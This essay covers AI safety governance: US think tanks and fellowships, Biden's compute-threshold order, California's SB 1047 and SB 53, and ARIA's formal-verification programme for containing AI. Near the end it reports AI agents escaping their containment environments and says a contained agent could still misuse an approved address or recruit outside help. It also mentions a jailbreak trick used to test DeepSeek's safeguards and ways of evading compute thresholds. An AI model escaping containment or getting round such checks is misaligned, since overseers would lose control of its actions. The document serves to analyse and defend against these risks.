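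Ministers have meanwhile returned to the aims of April 2023. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to pursue growth, prosperity and better public services.

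## AI safety in Washington: think tanks, fellowships and the US institute

The White House took up AI safety in 2016, seven years before Britain set up its taskforce, but the United States didn't announce a safety institute until the Bletchley summit. In between, Open Philanthropy funded a think tank at Georgetown University and fellowships that placed technical specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. People from the think tank and the fellowships helped shape chip export controls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and since then the states have passed most of the binding rules on AI.

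### The White House workshops of 2016

President Obama's science office announced four public workshops on AI in May 2016. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), they covered law and governance, AI for social good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. The safety workshop took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, a week after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. The university's *Recorded Sessions* lists the speakers at a technical meeting the day before, including Dario Amodei, Richard Mallah of FLI, and an official from IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence services. IARPA's director at the time, Jason Matheny, had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

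The White House published its report that October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising" because it recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. But the White House report also concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Trump won the presidency the next month, and his first administration focused on research spending and competition with China.

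### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as director. The grant was about ten times as large as Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley. Two more grants in 2021 brought CSET's total to about $102 million.

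Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. Governments would probably face growing demands to act on AI, and officials would need good advice. The funder also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, that national security officials cared too much about being ahead of rivals. A country with the best technology can still have an accident with it, or set off an arms race that makes everyone less safe. Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that the centre could provoke regulation too early by drawing attention to AI.

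Matheny hired people whom officials already trusted. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Ben Buchanan taught cybersecurity at Georgetown. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. She later joined OpenAI's board and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

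Much of the centre's best-known research was about China and computer chips. Saif Khan and his colleagues traced the supply chain for advanced chips and found that China depended on manufacturing equipment from a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Together, the three countries' governments could limit China's supply of chips, whereas governments cannot easily stop people from copying an algorithm or a dataset.

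Several of the centre's staff then joined the Biden administration. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, and Khan and Tarun Chhabra worked for the National Security Council. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used official records to show that Matheny also brought in Buchanan, who became one of the main designers of the government's October 2022 restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

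Export controls are an odd result for a centre whose funder had warned against pursuing superiority. Supporters in the safety field argue that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if fewer countries can train the most powerful models, and that a lead gives developers time to be careful. Critics reply that the controls push China to make its own chips and that they damage the trust such an agreement would need.

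The Washington Examiner also raises a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money paid for CSET, invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and Anthropic later lobbied for the controls. Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and worked only for the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so Moskovitz was not paying for his work in the White House. The article does not show that Anthropic influenced the controls, and in 2022 many national security officials wanted them for military reasons.

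### Horizon's fellows and the Politico articles

Two people who had worked at CSET later took senior roles at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, one as a co-founder. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, trains them in how the government works, and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus stipends.

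Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff with technical training, so a free specialist is attractive. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Other fellowships use similar arrangements, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation, and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight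 from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant dangers instead of rules that would restrict companies now.

Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and lets host offices direct fellows' work. The Examiner's article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays disputing that AI threatens human survival.

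Horizon names its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. But a voter reading a bill cannot know whether a fellow drafted it. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers first claim on advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

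Screening rules also cannot make Horizon fully independent of its donors. If most applicants already worry about the same dangers as the donors, fellows may share the donors' views without being told what to think. *Effective altruism's* main website advertised the 2026 fellowship under "AI safety & policy". But five technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and without such fellows a Senate office might well have got its technical advice from a company.

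### RAND's part in the 2023 order

In 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, which has long-standing military contracts. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million for work on AI in 2023, a small part of RAND's budget. In April that year Matheny called for the government to license AI developers, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). In 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried that the centre he was then founding might lead to regulation too soon.

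On 19 September 2023, Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that AI could help a lone attacker start a pandemic, and suggested security rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another of the three witnesses, Murdick, testified for CSET, which, like RAND, had large Open Philanthropy grants.

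Biden signed his order, which used the same number, on 30 October. A week earlier, Matheny had told RAND's staff that their analyses had informed a coming White House action. Politico reported in December that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

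In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. It covered many of the same subjects, but usually in a weaker form:

| Subject | Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Report those with over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for large training runs | Report those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second; propose rules for identifying foreign customers |
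| Theft of models | Require developers to protect them | Require developers to report their protections |
| Safety reviews | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Require developers to report their own test results |
| Synthetic DNA | Require screening of customers and orders | Write a screening framework and apply it to federally funded research |

Even the threshold for clusters was higher than Alstott had suggested. A cluster needed about 100,000 of the best chips of 2023 to reach 10²⁰ operations a second at the precision usually used for training. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it the previous December to avoid conflicts of interest.

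Still, there is good evidence that RAND influenced section 4. Alstott published the number six weeks before the order, and Matheny claimed credit before he faced any accusations. RAND had little to do with other parts of the order, such as those on civil rights, workers and immigration.

### Where 10²⁶ comes from

To estimate how much computation a language model's training needs, engineers multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens it learns from, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes

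6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. GPT-4 probably took about a fifth of that. A cluster at the order's threshold could in theory reach 10²⁶ in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, and in practice would need perhaps a month.

The 10²⁶ threshold is a round number somewhat above what the largest models of the time used, not a level at which anyone had found that models become dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by people from companies, universities and nonprofits including GovAI, suggested exempting models below it and estimated that a model at that level would cost around $100 million or more to train, so the exemption would spare students and small companies. The European Union chose 10²⁵, which covered several existing models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describes the American choice as a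 way to concentrate on the few models most likely to have new and unpredictable abilities. The higher threshold may miss a dangerous model below it.

The order set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler doubted that this made sense, because specialised biological models need much less computing than chatbots and the quality of their data matters more.

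Companies above the main threshold, or planning to cross it, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and how they guarded them;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) listed the model abilities that companies had to report on until official guidance was ready, including making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-copying. These were largely the dangers that safety researchers had been writing about. The order gave the government no new power to stop a release, so a company could report alarming results and still release the model.

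Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the act far beyond its purpose. A law from Congress would have settled that question and been harder for the next president to undo.

A fixed threshold also has practical problems. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold covers more small companies and gives the government more reports to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no government has an independent way to verify the amounts companies report, and that a developer might stay under the threshold by splitting up its training or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. *Frontier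 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no computing threshold. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can test them until at least part of the training is done, whereas a developer can estimate computing before training starts. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using computing as a first filter, followed by tests.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, leaving little time to test the threshold. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found no known model above the 10²⁶ threshold as late as February 2025.

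### The US AI Safety Institute

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for careful work on measurement, to write guidelines for testing AI. Two days after Biden signed it, Vice-President Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024.

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST that AI safety research often cited itself and lacked correction from outside experts. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Its unnamed sources said the staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the agency's objectivity. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*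 later cited his view that people face a 50 per cent chance of "doom" once AI reaches human-level intelligence.

The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety in April anyway. He was highly qualified, having co-invented the training method behind ChatGPT and founded a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The staff's concern was still reasonable, because NIST relies on industries and scientists to accept its measurements as neutral, and a forecast of doom is a personal judgement that no one can measure. VentureBeat's sources do not show how many NIST employees shared that concern.

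In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The joint tests with Britain's institute followed that autumn. Kelly left in February 2025. In June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that national security had for too long been a pretext for regulation and censorship. Like Britain's institute, which had been renamed four months earlier, CAISI kept its work on hacking and biological weapons. It also began assessing foreign models. In September it found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Chinese models are a politically convenient target for an American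 agency, but others can check the result because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models.

### California's two bills

With no federal law expected, the safety field turned to California, where most of the leading companies are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode Justice. The bill defined the models it covered using the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

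OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size without considering how people used them, so it could cover a large model doing harmless work but miss a small one making decisions in a hospital.

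Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and follow one; no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Large developers publish one and follow it |
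| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model, where a violation caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

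SB 53 passed mostly because it required less of developers than Wiener's 2024 bill. The largest developers had already published safety plans, so the new law mainly required them to keep doing so and to be truthful. Anthropic endorsed it. Trade associations still objected, and OpenAI argued that companies following European or federal rules should not have to meet separate state ones. Still, the opposition was much milder than in 2024. Most of the provisions Wiener dropped would have restricted developers before any harm occurred. A $1 million fine also means little to a company worth hundreds of billions, so the law depends heavily on embarrassment and on employees willing to speak.

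### Other states, and Washington in 2026

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed laws on more familiar dangers, including one, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and another that bans AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional.

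Many technology companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers, Trump accepted some oversight. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord accurately, because nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence'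 Czar* (2026) reported. The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it a dialogue on AI and does not use the term "super intelligence".

Both sides have also put money into elections. In 2022 a group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former CSET researcher, who lost a congressional primary in Oregon. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose what they consider excessive regulation. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public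 First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic wants regulation that its rivals would also have to follow, so its donation is an imperfect measure of the safety field's strength.

### How much the safety field caused

The field's influence is easiest to trace in the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. People from the field proposed it, helped put it in Biden's executive order, and then used it in SB 1047. It remains in SB 53, though the order is no longer in force. Without their work, Biden would probably still have issued an order, since ChatGPT had alarmed Congress and seven companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023. But the order would probably have included less on biological weapons and very large training runs.

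The field also deserves much of the credit for California's law. Its organisations sponsored both bills, and its scientists supported Wiener against most of the industry. Their support was not enough to stop Newsom from vetoing the first bill, and he signed only the version that companies could accept.

Chip controls had broader backing. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and both parties wanted to slow China's military. CSET's research and alumni probably influenced how the 2022 rules worked and how early they came, but the government would probably have adopted some version of them without CSET.

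The 2026 accord owes more to the summer's security failures. Trump was still dismissing guardrails for AI on 14 September, two weeks before he signed the accord. The timing suggests that the break-ins and the companies' own calls for restraint changed his position, though no one outside his administration can be sure. Safety researchers had long asked for external audits, so the companies already had a proposal to work from, and the one they signed has no penalties.

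## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: guarantees from formal verification

Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has paid mathematicians and computer scientists to find out to what extent they can prove that AI systems are safe. ARIA is a government agency that funds risky research under directors who serve for a few years each. Its *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million, which probably makes the programme the largest public attempt to prove how AI systems behave. It is separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies have already built. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but not to prove that a model is safe.

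David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems and let them act only within proven limits. His method was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers already do this for some computer chips and aircraft controls.

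### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the design. Its 17 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. They argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they know that the car always gives way. Even in unchanged conditions the evidence is weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without failing.

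Their alternative has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The AI system can remain a black box. If the verifier accepts the certificate, it doesn't matter how the system arrived at its plan or who wrote the proof.

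The result is usually a bound on a probability. If *M* is the world model and *S* the specification, the certificate shows that

P(the system breaks *S*, according to *M*) ≤ *e*.

The real world may differ from *M*. Suppose that the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to *d*. Then all that follows about the real world is

P(the system really breaks *S*) ≤ *e* + *d*.

If *e* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.05, the bound is 0.051. The proof gives a chance of failure of one in a thousand, but the real chance could be about one in twenty. When *e* is this small, nearly all of the bound comes from the model's error, *d*. Reducing *e* a hundredfold, to 0.00001, would only lower the bound to 0.05001, while halving *d* would lower it to 0.026.

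Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification in a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. Over *n* steps, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this minimum is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

Their remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. If engineers know that a pump fails one time in a hundred, they can use that figure. If they can't estimate the rate, they can require a proof that holds for every failure rate between zero and 10 per cent. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and it still fails if the true rate is 15 per cent.

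### A power grid and a chatbot

Some systems are much easier to model than others. Britain's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz, and its operator has to keep the frequency within half a hertz of that. Suppose a controller acts once a second and removes a fifth of any deviation, while changes in supply and demand add at most 0.05 hertz. If the deviation is no more than 0.5 hertz now, then a second later it is no more than

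0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45.

The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the frequency never leaves its limits. One line of arithmetic covers every possible sequence of disturbances, which no amount of testing could do. But if a power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.2 hertz, the deviation could reach 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 hertz. The proof would still be correct, but the disturbance would be larger than it assumed.

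A neural network might control a power grid with thousands of connected parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that nobody may be able to find a direct proof that such a network keeps the grid stable. The programme is betting on certificates that a neural network learns and a small, trusted program checks. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

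Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot that must never give harmful advice as an example of a hard case. Telling someone with a headache to take ibuprofen is usually fine, but it may injure a person with a stomach ulcer who hasn't mentioned it. To prove the chatbot safe, a company would need a world model that covers the user's health, what she does with the advice and much else. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

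The model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the system must then be safe throughout that range. This works quite well for an electricity grid, because engineers can bound how fast demand changes. But a chatbot's user might do almost anything with an answer, and if the model allows for all of it, hardly any useful answer will pass the safety check.

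### How this differs from the off-switch theorem

Russell worked on both guaranteed safe AI and the off-switch game, but their proofs establish different things. The off-switch theorem is about the incentives of an idealised machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, without anyone having to specify what she wants. Because the machine is unsure what is best for her, it has a reason to let her stop it.

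A safety certificate covers what a particular system does, whatever its aims. Someone has to write the requirement in advance, and the certificate shows that the system will probably not violate it, if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want requirements that a system can satisfy completely, rather than scores it can always raise.

The two proofs therefore fail under different conditions. The off-switch theorem no longer applies if training has given a machine the wrong goal, but a certificate for the machine's behaviour still does. The certificate doesn't protect against harms that its specification leaves out. A certified grid controller could keep the frequency within its limits by cutting off a hospital, whereas a machine in an assistance game would treat the hospital's objection as evidence about what people want. A certificate also doesn't show that a system is "provably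 beneficial", in Russell's phrase, because a chatbot that never answers will meet most safety specifications without benefiting anyone.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" presents proofs as a promising and neglected approach, a view most of its co-authors could accept. Two of them, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence that people can be sure of controlling, because even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

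Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Chips would run only software with such a proof. In their bioterrorism example, an AI system would not design a virus without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, a DNA-synthesis machine would not make it, and drones would not fly to spread it. Most of the software would be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. An AI system would learn a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into code. They admit that a system might need human-level intelligence to explain its own knowledge in this way, and some researchers think that would be too late.

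They base their argument that there is no other path on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

This is correct for a machine that somebody has described completely, but finding a proof may be impractical. The only proof might amount to checking every state, and a memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So failing to find a proof is not evidence of a flaw. A proof also covers only the machine as described, while a real attacker might overheat the chip or bribe its owner. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the physical problem and list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among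 the challenges still to solve.

The virus example is harder to defend. According to a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn by observation. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote that paper. A DNA synthesis machine can provably refuse every sequence on a list of known dangers, but that is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that a new sequence is safe.

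### Objections about complexity

Doubts about provable safety predate both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that an advanced system could be proved safe only if it were a fictitious design that needs far too much computing power to build. He also pointed out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The paper suggests that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system is probably impossible.

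Dalrymple and colleagues answer the point about physics well. Current theories are extremely accurate for the conditions in which computers operate, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. As for complexity, the verifier can check a system's proposed action without analysing the whole system. Engineers can also make a long proof easier to find by dividing it into parts, though somebody first has to work out how to divide it. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that if the number of possible proofs doubles with each added symbol, a search for one 40-symbol proof covers about a trillion candidates, while two searches for 20-symbol proofs cover about two million.

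A more basic objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to seize power only if the world were predictable enough, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a capable system could keep correcting its plan as events unfold without ever having a model accurate enough for a proof. Humans may also be unable to read or check the model that guides it.

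They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is their best answer, because an engineer can examine the assumption about disturbances in the grid and ask what happens if a power station fails. It is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't show that the final guarantee will be strong enough to rely on.

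### ARIA changes course

ARIA divided the original programme into three technical areas. It has since cancelled one and changed the purpose of another:

| Original area | Purpose | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages for models and specifications, and software to check certificates | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | Train AI to build world models and produce systems with certificates | Cancelled in 2025 |
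| Applications | Try the gatekeeper on energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems | Redirected to cybersecurity first |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Many of them use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. Ohad Kammar of Edinburgh leads the work on the core language, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, another co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", leads a project on certifying AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further £14.2 million in 2025 for the software platform and ways for people to use it. Six more teams, from law, economics and related fields, study how the public could help decide which risks are acceptable.

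Nine teams worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In another project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

ARIA (2025) offered the largest single grant, £18 million, to one organisation in the machine-learning area, with a deadline of 1 October. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop most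 of the abilities the grant was meant to produce. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

The plan had also depended on politics, since Dalrymple had hoped that a working gatekeeper would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also says that rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. That spring, Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The programme is due to end in late 2027.

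Cancelling a grant that probably had no suitable applicant was sensible. But the machine-learning area was where researchers would have trained AI systems to work within proven limits. Without that work, the programme is mostly about using AI to verify other things.

Bengio is pursuing a related idea at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) lists LawZero among the institute's grantees. Its "Scientist AI" is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own, and it could block another system's action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high. Its output would be an estimated probability rather than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would still count this as a guarantee if the estimate provably approaches a correct bound as computing power increases, although a user still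 wouldn't know how close today's estimate is to that bound.

### What proof-writing AI has changed

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be labour. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and in practice more, because the effort grows faster than the code. But verified flight software on a helicopter withstood expert attackers in a programme that the Pentagon's research agency ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, joined ARIA as chief executive in February 2026.

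AI has made proofs much easier to write. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. A 2025 benchmark tested whether general-purpose models could write code to meet more than 12,000 specifications and prove that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used an ordinary AI model to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

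Untrustworthy AI can do this work, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests, since a proof has to cover every case. A model can pass a set of ten tests, for example, by memorising the ten answers.

But a model can still satisfy a specification that omits important requirements. On its own, the zlib theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. The benchmark supplied specifications that somebody had already written, and writing them is the part of the work that AI has changed least. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system remains "genuinely hard", and she expects people to spend more of their time checking them as AI takes over the proofs. Making proofs easier reduces *e* in the bound above, or makes it possible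 to prove a bound at all, but does not reduce *d*.

Computer security is well suited to formal verification because a specification can be fairly short and the need is urgent. Anthropic's models have reportedly found thousands of software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software that contains AI agents. The teams are to work in eight-week rounds, and independent attackers are to test the results of each round.

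The projects on containing AI agents come closest to the programme's original purpose. In 2026 agents at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them, and verified software might have closed some of the gaps they used. A proof that a container passes traffic only to approved addresses holds whatever the agent inside does. The agent could still misuse an approved address or persuade someone outside to help.
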